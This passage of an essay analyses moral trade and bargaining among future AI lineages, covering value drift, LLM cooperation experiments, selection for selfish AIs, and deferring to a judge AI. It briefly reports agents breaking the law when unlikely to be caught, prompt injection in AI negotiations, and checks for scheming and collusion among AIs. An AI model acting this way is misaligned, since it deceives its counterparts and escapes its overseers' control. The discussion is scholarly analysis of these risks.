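AIs also have advantages over people here. Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI needn't age, it can use error correction to keep an exact record of its goals, and it may be possible to reset it to an earlier state if its goals drift. In a treaty, each lineage could leave a copy of its original values with the others and agree to regular comparisons between that copy and its current values.

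The comparison would show that something had changed, but not whether the change broke the treaty. If a lineage that cared about happiness came to think that fish can suffer, it might see this as learning while its partners saw it as drift. Resetting the lineage would erase something it now considered true. If the treaty didn't allow any change, no lineage could correct a moral mistake.

A better treaty would restrict a successor's actions but not its values. For example, it could require every later version to stay out of certain galaxies, whatever it came to want there. This would work as long as the successor would lose more than it gained by breaking the treaty. But a change in values can increase what it would gain. Under the Milky Way deal, the majority gives up little while it has little use for distant galaxies. If its successors came to want as many galaxies as possible, they would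 have to give up far more to keep the deal, even if neither side had grown stronger.

A lineage could also try to give its successors a lasting desire to keep promises. Its partners would then depend on that value surviving while others changed, so they might reasonably ask for a deposit as well.

### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have started to test whether language models cooperate and bargain with each other, so far mostly over points or money. Such bargaining is not yet moral trade between lineages, because a model instructed to collect points gives up nothing it values by agreeing to a split, and it has no successors to bind.

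An early experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), did include generations. Groups of 12 agents played a donor game, in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does best by keeping its own resources while the others give. Agents could see some of what their partners had done before. After each generation, the more successful half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

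Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could pay to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two models didn't benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so early differences may have had lasting effects. These models are now old. Each group contained copies of only one model, so the experiment shows how a strategy can pass down a line of similar agents, but not how different lineages would treat each other.

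In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another and against standard strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. In each round of this game, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers varied how likely each match was to end after a given round, which changes how much a player has to lose by betraying its partner.

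They also analysed nearly 32,000 of the models' written explanations. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted when matches were likely to be short. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. So lineages with similar aims could still differ in how safe they are as partners. But the prisoner's dilemma gives players only two moves and no way to propose a deal.

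For a large competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues asked people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents reached agreement more often, while dominant agents claimed larger shares. Some entrants used prompt injection, writing messages that trick the other model into following the sender's instructions. A lineage that can be tricked into revealing the least it would accept loses much of its bargaining power, even if it is otherwise rational.

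Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) came closer to testing inspectable code in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Their models could read their opponents' programs and submitted programs to play a game for them. Some programs cooperated, some pursued the highest score, and some were deceptive. The programs were short enough for a model to read from beginning to end, which is much easier than inspecting another AI's mind.

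## Whether lineages that trade survive competition

Lineages that keep every bargain could still lose most of the future if others grow faster. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources, and each earns 10% on its resources in every period. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on what it values, such as happy lives or great art, so it grows by only 9%. After t periods, the slower lineage's share of their combined resources is:

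1.09^t / (1.09^t + 1.10^t)

| Periods | Slower lineage's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 500 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |

Nobody has attacked anyone or broken a promise. But once every reachable galaxy has an owner, the slower lineage has no room left to grow and only its small share to use. It might see no cause for alarm before then, because after 100 periods it has about 5,500 times as much as it started with.

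Trade can narrow this gap. A lineage may earn more on its resources if it swaps planets it can't use for stars it can use. If it still spends a tenth of its earnings, it needs to earn about 11.1% to keep up with a rival that earns 10% and reinvests everything. But the rival can trade for stars too. Other moral trades slow growth, because a lineage that agrees to use painless programs that need more computing power, or to leave some galaxies untouched, has less to invest. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on deals that slow a lineage's growth.

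### Selection for selfish AIs

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AIs. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends harm. He relies on three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three, because companies use many different AIs, they copy the ones that work best, and new versions keep many features of the old ones.

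In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The less scrupulous agents can do everything the others can, and can also break the law when they expect to get away with it, so they tend to win and other companies copy them. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because its well-behaved AIs would lose to somebody else's. Selection could work very fast, since AIs might go through millions of generations in a human lifetime. The same reasoning applies to bargains, because a lineage that breaks a promise whenever the gain exceeds the likely penalty has more options than one that always keeps its word.

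In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them without looking much like evolution in the wild. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions. In typical natural selection, variations are small and blind, and offspring inherit traits from only a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, make large changes to their systems, can partly foresee the effects, and borrow ideas from competitors.

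Boudry and Friederich therefore think that AI development may be closer to domestication, in which breeders choose the animals they want, often docile ones. Even a ruthless market could work this way if customers want obedient AIs. They compare AI with other risky technologies such as aviation, where an airline that saved money by accepting more crashes would soon lose its passengers.

This reply depends on someone doing the choosing. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral", that is, if they competed and reproduced without human supervision. Lineages that own galaxies and build their own successors would be feral in this sense.

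Each lineage could still plan its successors carefully and might copy its values without error. That would stop it from gradually becoming selfish, but it wouldn't protect its share of resources. The lineage that grows at 9% falls to 1% even if its values never change, because nobody is choosing which lineages grow.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count as an evolutionary future if the main parties could have agreed to it at the start. So a lasting settlement among lineages would be a chosen future, even if no lineage got exactly what it wanted.

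His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected farming if they could have chosen for the whole world, but nobody could.

Something similar could happen to digital minds that compete for work. They might come to enjoy only work, or to fear doing it badly. In an extreme case suggested by Nick Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. If competition changes what the main decision-makers want, stopping it later won't restore the old values, because the people or AIs choosing the future will already have the new ones.

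Competition may be more powerful than it looks today. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might help their economies. Assadi gives two reasons why societies may not stay free to make such inefficient choices. First, rich societies can afford them, but if a given amount of resources can produce only so much wealth, population growth could eventually push incomes back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so quickly that the most competitive way of organising a society has little time to spread before another becomes better. If progress slowed, selection would have more time to work.

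He describes three conditions, each of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A government with power over everyone could ban practices that help groups compete but that few people want. If one lineage created it by conquest, the others would lose their say, and the future would again depend on one set of values. If the lineages created it by agreement, they would have to settle who ran it. It would also have to last, since a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the future.
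- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Groups can restrain themselves without a central government, as countries did when they limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If both lineages in the growth example agreed to spend a tenth of their earnings, each would grow at 9% and keep its half. But either could gain by secretly reinvesting more, so they would need a way to enforce the contract.
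- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a group can ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in much the same way.

Defence protects only what a lineage already holds, however. It wouldn't stop a faster lineage from reaching the empty galaxies first.

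If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are absent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that there will be no world government. If there isn't one, they see a 60% chance that strong coordination will fail as well, and if both are missing, a 50% chance that there will be no strong defensive advantage. They should then put the probability of an evolutionary future at no less than:

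0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%

To get this minimum below 1% with equal odds at each step, they would have to give each condition at least a 78% chance of arising after the previous ones had failed. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AIs first. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence about how the future will go, but he doesn't defend any particular estimate.

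### Saving now and spending later

The slower lineage could avoid falling behind by waiting. If it reinvests everything for 500 periods, it grows at 10% and still has half of the resources at the end, all of which it can then spend on what it values. In total, it spends about 87 times as much as a lineage that spends a tenth of its earnings throughout and everything it has left at the end.

A lineage that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with copies of itself both need resources first. So selection needn't favour a lineage that values expansion for its own sake over one that expands as a means to something else. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano.

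In space, a lineage might be able to preserve its goals with almost no competitive disadvantage. A self-replicating probe would already need to carry a huge amount of information to find its way and build more probes. Instructions to create happy lives once the expansion was over would add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only 0.01 light-years behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years. Collisions with dust and rocks would probably make more difference.

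The race would also end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable. While plenty of them remain unclaimed, even a lineage that cares about happiness may have reason to use up whole solar systems to send its probes slightly faster. That reason fades as the unclaimed galaxies run out, and a lineage has no need to use up the last galaxy it settles. If space had no such limit, a speed advantage of even one part in a trillion would eventually let the faster lineage surround the slower one.

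The plan works only if the lineage's successors still have its goals when they spend the resources. Making sure of this might slow its growth, because it has to test each change to its successors, while a lineage that doesn't care what its successors value can redesign them freely. If the two started with equal resources and testing cut the careful lineage's growth from 10% to 9.9% per period, it would have about 39% of their combined resources after 500 periods and only 1% after 5,000.

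A patient lineage also has to be able to spend its savings safely. If rivals could seize the galaxies of any lineage that stopped building weapons, it might have to keep postponing what it was saving for. Patience therefore depends on defence having the advantage over attack by the time expansion ends.

Some values can't be fully satisfied later. A lineage that wants to help people who are alive now will have missed its chance after 500 periods. A lineage that opposes suffering could still try to prevent more of it, but can't make up for what its own workers have already been through. Competition also limits moral trades, because a lineage that has to match its rivals' growth would fall behind if it promised them much restraint before the race is over.

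Even if patient lineages win, their values may be terrible. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines Christiano's argument that people who care most about the long-term future will gain influence over it, and that their values will be reasonably good. Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation, a standard tool in evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

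Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average. Suppose people with good long-term values start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. By time 10, the group with good values makes up about 60% of the population.

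Crawford then adds fanatics who also care about the long-term future. They start as 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The good group's share now rises to just over 20% and then falls. Solving the equation for later dates gives a share of about 1% by time 20.

Crawford finds it implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster. Fanatics often do well in frightening times and may seize power in ways that others wouldn't, but they may also lose influence because they are less willing to cooperate. He concludes that nobody should be confident about which group would win. The model is about people and their ideas, but the equation applies equally to AI lineages that spread by copying themselves.

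### How competition can produce cooperation

Millidge doubts that intense competition destroys every value except the drive to grow. His example is plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. The ocean still contains a huge variety of them, though one might expect a single perfect kind to replace the rest.

He gives several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so it usually has to give up one strength to gain another. A new species creates opportunities for others that can live off it or alongside it. And when a species becomes very common, others gain more from evolving ways to beat it, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

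Kindness can also be an advantage in competition, because a group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight among themselves. According to Millidge, affection and friendship evolved because they support cooperation, while anger and envy help people punish cheats and keep anyone from becoming too powerful. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, also describes a trend towards cooperation alongside competition, in both multicellular organisms and human societies. But he thinks it is unclear whether competition or a unified government will shape the future.

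These examples give some reason to think that some variety and some kindness would survive, but less reason to think that any particular set of values would. A lineage that helps its partners may gain from doing so, but one that leaves galaxies untouched because it thinks they are beautiful gains nothing it can use to compete. If acting on the correct moral view also brings no competitive advantage, competition could eliminate that view and still leave a varied, cooperative world.

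Millidge also sets out conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve, and AI lineages would meet some of them better than others.

**Roughly equal power.** A lineage that can defeat all the others together has little need to cooperate. Suppose ten lineages start out equal, and nine grow at 9% per period while one grows at 10%. The fast one would take about 240 periods to outweigh the other nine combined. The others could act together before then if they saw the danger. Without some way to stop it, unequal growth would eventually end the rough equality.

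Two lineages can both gain from trade when they want different resources, locations or times. But Millidge warns that an AI obsessed with paperclips and another obsessed with staplers would have fewer chances to trade than two people would, because people each want many things at different times.

**Repeated dealings, memory and reputation.** Suppose two lineages each get 3 from every round in which they both keep a bargain. A lineage that cheats gets 5 once, but trust then collapses and each gets only 1 per round. If δ is the probability of another round, keeping the bargain has an expected total of 3/(1 − δ), and cheating has an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is therefore better when δ is above one half.

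*Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which successful strategies started by cooperating and retaliated when betrayed, without any authority to enforce cooperation. AI lineages could remember every past deal and might never die, which would help them sustain cooperation. But future dealings would count for little if the lineages were about to settle in distant galaxies, or if one expected to destroy the other.

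**Good communication.** Neighbouring lineages could exchange far more information than people can. Distant ones would wait millions of years for a reply.

Much of human morality exists to deal with people who might cheat. AIs might be able to read one another's minds well enough to make cheating impossible. That would make bargains safer, but Millidge thinks many of the values people developed to keep one another honest could then disappear.

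People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which stealing would benefit them. A superintelligent AI might be able to. It could still conclude that it should never cheat, but its partners would then be relying on a calculation whose result could change with the circumstances.

The prospects look best for neighbouring lineages of similar strength that expect to deal with each other for a long time.

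### Cooperating only with your own kind

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses an example to show how cooperation could survive even among ruthless competitors. It starts with the hawk-dove game, in which two animals meet over a prize worth V = 2 and the loser of any fight suffers harm of C = 4. Hawks always fight. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Doves never fight, so two Doves share the prize and get 1 each. If a Dove meets a Hawk, the Dove gets nothing and the Hawk gets 2.

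The example then adds Own-cooperators, which fight Hawks and Doves but share with one another. The table gives the average payoff to the type on the left:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against an Own-cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Own-cooperator | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs represent reproductive success, so types with higher average payoffs spread. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone follows it, a rare alternative can't invade. Own-cooperators pass this test because they get 1 from one another, while a Hawk among them gets −1 and a Dove gets 0.

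Lineages that trade can also spread from small numbers. If they make up 10% of a population and the rest are half Hawks and half Doves, their average payoff is 0.55, compared with 0.45 for Doves and 0.35 for Hawks.

But this is cooperation within a lineage. Suppose there are two lineages, A and B, and each shares only with its own members. When a member of A meets a member of B, they fight and each expects −1. If A makes up 60% of the population, the averages are:

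- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2
- B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

A therefore grows until B is gone. Being common can be a disadvantage for plankton, but here it is an advantage, so diversity disappears. The payoffs also don't depend on what a lineage values, so one that tortured digital minds would be just as stable as one that cared for them.

Moral trade needs a wider rule of sharing with anyone who follows the same rule, whatever else they value. Members of A and B would then get 1 from every meeting, and neither lineage would drive out the other. But A would have to recognise a cooperator whose goals were nothing like its own.

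Suppose some Hawks pretend to be cooperators. An impostor that fools its partner takes the whole prize of 2, while one that its partner detects ends up in a fight and expects −1. If cooperators detect impostors with probability q, an impostor averages:

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

If q is greater than one third, this is less than the 1 that honest cooperators get from one another. So, at least with these payoffs, recognition doesn't have to be perfect when impostors are rare.

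If cooperators share equally with Doves, Doves do as well as cooperators, and their numbers can drift upwards. Once Doves make up more than two thirds of the population, Hawks can invade by exploiting them. The cooperators could prevent this by keeping slightly more than half. If they gave a Dove 0.9 and kept 1.1, Doves would do slightly worse than cooperators and couldn't spread among them. For lineages, this would be like giving a peaceful member a slightly smaller share if it refused to help defend the others.

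Equal shares also assume equal strength. If a lineage's chance of winning a fight is p, fighting is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4 to it. When p is above about 83%, that exceeds the 1 it would get by accepting half, so it would do better to attack. A wider rule would survive unequal growth only if it gave stronger lineages larger shares or committed the others to defending the weaker side.

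## What still has to be decided when nobody judges values

Before AI lineages can trade, somebody has to settle who the parties are, what each owns, what happens if talks fail, which acts are off limits and when the deal takes effect. The answers could come from a rule that doesn't mention anyone's values, from power, or from a moral judgement. If any answer needs a moral judgement, the compromise still needs a judge, though perhaps one with a limited role.

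### Who counts as a party

Bargaining rules such as Nash's start from a list of parties, and a lineage that can copy itself can change the list. Suppose two equally strong lineages want to divide 100 galaxies, value every galaxy equally, and would destroy 20 of them in a fight. Each expects 40 from fighting, so Nash's rule gives each 40 plus half of the 20 that peace saves, or 50. If one lineage splits into nine with identical values, the nine together still expect 40 from a fight, but they are now nine of the ten parties sharing the 20. They get 40 + 18 = 58, and the other lineage gets 42.

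Elections have a similar weakness. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that markets and democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, but they accept that cheap copying could break a system of one vote per AI, because whoever bought the most computing power could get the most votes. They suggest denying votes to AIs that only do a particular person's bidding, capping the AIs' combined share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. The best remedy, they say, depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally, a question no neutral rule can answer.

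The list of parties can be based on power, without any philosophy, by including only those strong enough to cause trouble if the others leave them out. But few people would be happy with that test alone. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* reports the case for welcoming many moral outlooks, then adds in brackets that Nazis are not welcome. Most readers would agree, but excluding a group because of what it values requires a judgement about values.

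### Beings who cannot bargain

A being that has nothing to offer and can't cause trouble is left out of a bargain based on power. In their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much past moral progress came from groups that stood up for themselves through persuasion, protests and strikes. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do this, and neither can people who don't exist yet. Digital minds may be the hardest case, because designers could make them never complain and even enjoy servitude that might still be wrong.

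In a system of trade, somebody else has to care about these beings and pay to protect them. Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly hopeful. They argue that if treating digital minds well costs little, a minority that cares could buy much better treatment from a majority that doesn't.

The outcome depends heavily, though, on how many resources humane designs require. Suppose lineages that don't care about their digital workers hold 99% of all resources, and one that does care holds 1%. If humane designs would take 0.5% of the other lineages' resources, the caring lineage could protect every worker by giving up about half of what it owns. If they would take 2%, it could protect only about half of the workers before it ran out. These figures don't depend on how much the workers suffer. If no lineage cares about the workers, they get no protection, however few resources it would take.

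The workers might become parties themselves. Goldstein and Salib propose legal rights and duties for AIs that have their own goals, which could let an unhappy worker quit or sue. But rights would do little for a worker designed never to want to use them. A guardian could speak for such workers, but if it followed their wishes, it would ask for nothing. Someone would have to decide what was good for them before the guardian could ask for that instead.

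Even a judge would find it hard to tell whether a mind that never complains has a good life. A chicken can't speak, but it can struggle, which is some evidence of pain. The uncomplaining mind gives no such evidence, and it may really be content. Value systems disagree about whether contentment is enough to make its life good.

People could also lose their bargaining power if AI did all the valuable work. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to respond by taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, so that people remain the economy's main customers. This depends on people keeping the vote. In a model they cite, elites extend the vote because the poor might otherwise revolt, but a government with enough AI police might have little to fear from a revolt. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology could also make citizens more dangerous to governments, and that AIs with goals of their own might make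 similar demands. They leave open which effect would be stronger.

### Who starts with what

Several rules for sharing out the universe sound fair and mention nobody's values. Suppose lineage A reaches most galaxies first, lineage B has the most human users, and lineage C has neither advantage:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever arrives first keeps the galaxy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Equal shares for each lineage | 33% | 33% | 33% |
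| Equal shares for each user | 10% | 60% | 30% |

If A has the right values and those values are linear in resources, its starting share is worth 0.70, 0.33 or 0.10 of the best possible future, depending on the rule. Each lineage that can foresee this will argue for the rule that favors it.

Goldstein and Salib defend letting whoever arrives first keep what they take, which MacAskill has called "seizers keepers". They argue that common ownership gives nobody much reason to put a resource to use, while giving everyone a tiny share makes it costly to assemble anything large. Early owners needn't stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful.

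But "values them most" means "will pay the most", and a lineage can't pay with resources it doesn't have. The economics behind this argument makes the starting shares look more important. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result whoever owns what at first. "Efficient" means only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, so one lineage could own 99% of the galaxies in an efficient world. AI might bring the cost of bargaining close to zero, and Goldstein and Salib cite the term "Coasean singularity" for such a world, in which the main question left is who starts with what.

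Lineages with linear values could gain from trade even if they prefer the same galaxies. One could specialise in propulsion and the other in turning matter into computers. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so better technology would give both of them more. If it raised everyone's output by 20%, lineages that would have had 90 and 10 units would have 108 and 12. The smaller one would gain, but it would still have a tenth of the total.

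### What happens if talks fail

The fallback can change a deal as much as the starting shares do. Suppose the stronger of two lineages has a 75% chance of winning a war for 100 galaxies, and the war would destroy 20 of them. It expects 60 from fighting and its rival expects 20, so Nash's rule divides the galaxies 70–30. If instead neither may settle any galaxy until both agree, each gets nothing if talks fail, and the division becomes 50–50.

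The ban on settling leaves the stronger lineage 20 galaxies worse off, even though it sounds neutral. That lineage has no reason to accept the ban unless a referee is powerful enough to enforce it. You could defend the ban by arguing that nobody should profit from being good at war, but that is a moral principle, even if many value systems could accept it.

### Rules without rankings

Defenders of a settlement without a judge can reply that a referee and a constitution don't rank values. Goldstein and Salib separate the question of which institutions work best from that of which outcomes are best. Elections and individual rights let groups with conflicting values live together without resolving the conflict. A constitution can also put some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, as the US Bill of Rights does.

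This reply works for many acts. Almost every lineage that wants something from the future has a reason to ban experiments that might destroy the universe. Most would also ban theft and surprise attacks if they expected the others to obey. The lineages can agree on these bans themselves, and the referee only has to find out who broke them.

A constitution can forbid painful experiments on conscious beings, which puts preventing suffering above the experimenters' goals, or it can let each lineage do as it likes in its own galaxies, which puts the owners' freedom first. Leaving the matter to trade amounts to the second option, because other lineages would have to pay the experimenters to stop. Goldstein and Salib treat harm to outsiders as a failure of bargaining, since people who breathe polluted air could in principle pay the polluter to cut back, but the victims of the experiments have nothing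 to pay with.

The referee therefore does some of a judge's work. But enforcing a ban on torture requires far less agreement than deciding how much art, worship and happiness the universe should contain. Lineages that want very different futures might still agree to ban a few of the worst acts, and then nobody has to overrule anyone. If one lineage refuses, the others must either tolerate what it does or impose their moral view on it.

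### Whether markets and elections would still work

Goldstein and Salib think most of the usual arguments for markets and democracy would survive advanced AI and the settlement of space. Even a superintelligent planner might not replace markets, because people reveal much of what it would need to know only when they choose between real products at real prices. Voting may add less accuracy once everyone has excellent forecasts. But the power to remove bad rulers should become more valuable, since the future will be harder to predict and a dictator might live for a very long time.

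Voters can correct mistakes without knowing the best policy, by noticing that things are going badly and voting the government out. This works much less well when the victims can't vote. For example, a government that let lineages mistreat workers who don't complain might win every election.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about public goods depends on the number of voters. They draw on selectorate theory, in which leaders stay in power by rewarding the supporters they need. Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend and needs a majority. With ten voters, the leader can give six supporters 16.7 each. With a million voters, each supporter needed would get about 0.0002. Spending the 100 units on a public project worth 1 to everyone would therefore win more support than private payments in the large election, but not in the small one. If ten lineages had one vote each, the leader would do best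 to pay off six of them. Giving votes to individual minds would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which minds qualify.

The paper also measures welfare mainly by whether agents get what they prefer. It acknowledges that this could go wrong if wellbeing really consists of pleasure, art or friendship. An efficient market would then serve whatever preferences the lineages had locked in, and might produce little of real value.

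### When to strike the bargain

Any date chosen for the deal favours whoever is strong at the time. An early deal leaves out minds that don't exist yet, but by a later date the parties may have developed linear values and become harder to satisfy.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests aiming for a good position from which to choose later, which he calls "viatopia". A society that reaches it is heading for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life but can still get a good education. A society could likewise secure things that help with almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He would also like it to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their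 values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time.

Lineages could agree on most of the useful things without a judge. Arranging debates is harder, because whoever designs them needs a way to tell a better argument from a merely catchy one. MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, so a mistake in the design could last.

Goldstein and Salib object to his more formal definition, which requires a viatopia to have at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. The expected value of this coup is 0.2 × 50% = 10% of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would produce a society worth 45% for certain. Only the coup has any chance of meeting the definition, but keeping markets and democracy has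 more than four times the expected value. This is a good reason not to pursue the threshold regardless of what is lost, though it doesn't count against collecting wealth and knowledge first.

### A judge who might be wrong

Suppose the lineages wait and then ask a judge. Let r be the probability that the judge picks the correct view and gives it everything, and let v be the fraction of possible value that a compromise would secure on that view. If a wrong verdict is worth nothing, the compromise is better when:

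v > r

The Milky Way deal gives both sides at least 99% of what they want, so only a judge who was right at least 99% of the time could do better. At the other extreme, ten equal lineages have linear values and nothing to trade, and only one of them is right. Compromise gives that lineage 10% of what it wants, and a judge who was right 30% of the time would triple that on average.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) favours something like a judge. The writer would give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments, because such AIs could be wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people. The writer guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible world. If so, a judge would need to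 be right only one time in ten to match the compromise.

This guess rests on how sharply moral theories can conflict. Totalists want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. On critical-level views, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above a critical level. Suppose the same resources could support either 10,000 lives with a wellbeing of 1 or 10 lives with a wellbeing of 10. A totalist scores the two options at 10,000 and 100, so the second option is worth 1% of the first. If the critical level is 2, each life counts for its wellbeing minus 2, and the scores are −10,000 and 80.

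A wrong verdict can therefore be much worse than nothing. If a wrong verdict is worth w and the judge has a probability r of choosing correctly, the judge's expected value is r + (1 − r)w. When the critical-level view is right, wrongly following totalism gives w = −10,000/80 = −125, so even a judge with a 99% chance of choosing correctly has an expected value of 0.99 − 1.25 = −0.26. An even split would be far worse, at 0.5 − 62.5 = −62, because half of the resources would be certain to go to the wrong view. To avoid this, the critical-level lineage would have to persuade the totalists to create fewer, happier lives, or offer them something in return for doing so.

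The hardest number to estimate is r. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only after AIs had shown that they weren't scheming, had done well at philosophy, and had made good decisions in lower-stakes jobs such as running a company. Professional philosophers could help assess the AIs' philosophy. But if the correct view is as strange as many people on both sides of this debate expect, they might mark it as a mistake.

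Stefan Torges argues in Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) that if you deferred to an AI, you would still have to choose between one that follows the moral facts even if you dislike them, one that follows what you would value after long reflection, and one that serves your present values. If an AI told you that with enough thought you would come to value a particular crystal structure above everything else, that wouldn't make you care about crystals now. Torges thinks people could finish reflecting within months only by handing almost all of it to AI, and the selves they were deferring to might seem extremely alien.

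### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A judge who gives everything away at once can't use anything learned later. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time today and will be right 80% of the time after more study. Allocating half of the resources now and half later is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for allocating everything now. Allocating everything later would be worth 0.8 if nothing were lost by waiting.

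A bargain can be just as final. MacAskill argued in his interview with Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors we can't yet see. A permanent treaty could lock in several sets of guesses at once. Goldstein and Salib doubt that bargainers would want an unbreakable deal backed by AI, since contracts, elections and laws already offer commitments of different strengths and lengths. But a lineage that expects to grow weaker has a good reason to want such a deal. In the earlier example of two lineages with shifting power, the declining lineage's best option was to attack unless it could get a permanent promise.

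Rivals would also try to capture the judge. If the judge will give everything to one of ten equal lineages, controlling the judge raises a lineage's share from 10% to 100%. A lineage would usually gain much less by corrupting a referee who only settles border disputes. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AIs from several companies should have to agree on a plan before anyone hands over power, and that outside investigators should check for collusion.

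Agreement is strong evidence only if the AIs make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs choose among ten views and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong views, all three pick the right view 51% of the time and the same wrong view about 0.01% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is almost certainly correct. If there is also a 10% chance that shared training leads all three to the same mistake, a unanimous verdict is correct only about 82% of the time. In both cases the AIs disagree more than 40% of the time, so the lineages would still need some other way to decide.

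### Trading first and reflecting later

The lineages could compromise over some resources and let a judge decide how to use the rest. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources, while reflective AIs decide what to do with distant space. As in the Milky Way deal, people with common-sense views would give up little. They might still object if the AIs chose something that horrified them, and the agreement would have to specify whether they could stop the AIs.

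Lineages could also trade now and keep some galaxies in reserve while they find out whether a judge is any good. Suppose a compromise is worth 0.5, and a proposed judge is equally likely to have an r of 0.9 or 0.2. Trusting the judge with everything today is worth the average, 0.55. Suppose the lineages instead divide 20% of the resources now and test the judge before deciding about the rest. If the judge turns out to be good, the reserve is worth 0.9 per unit. If not, they divide it as well and get 0.5. The whole plan is worth:

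0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.66

The extra value comes from the test, so the plan fails if nobody can tell a good judge from a bad one. Someone would also have to guard the reserve, because a lineage that expected to lose under the judge would have a strong reason to seize those galaxies first.

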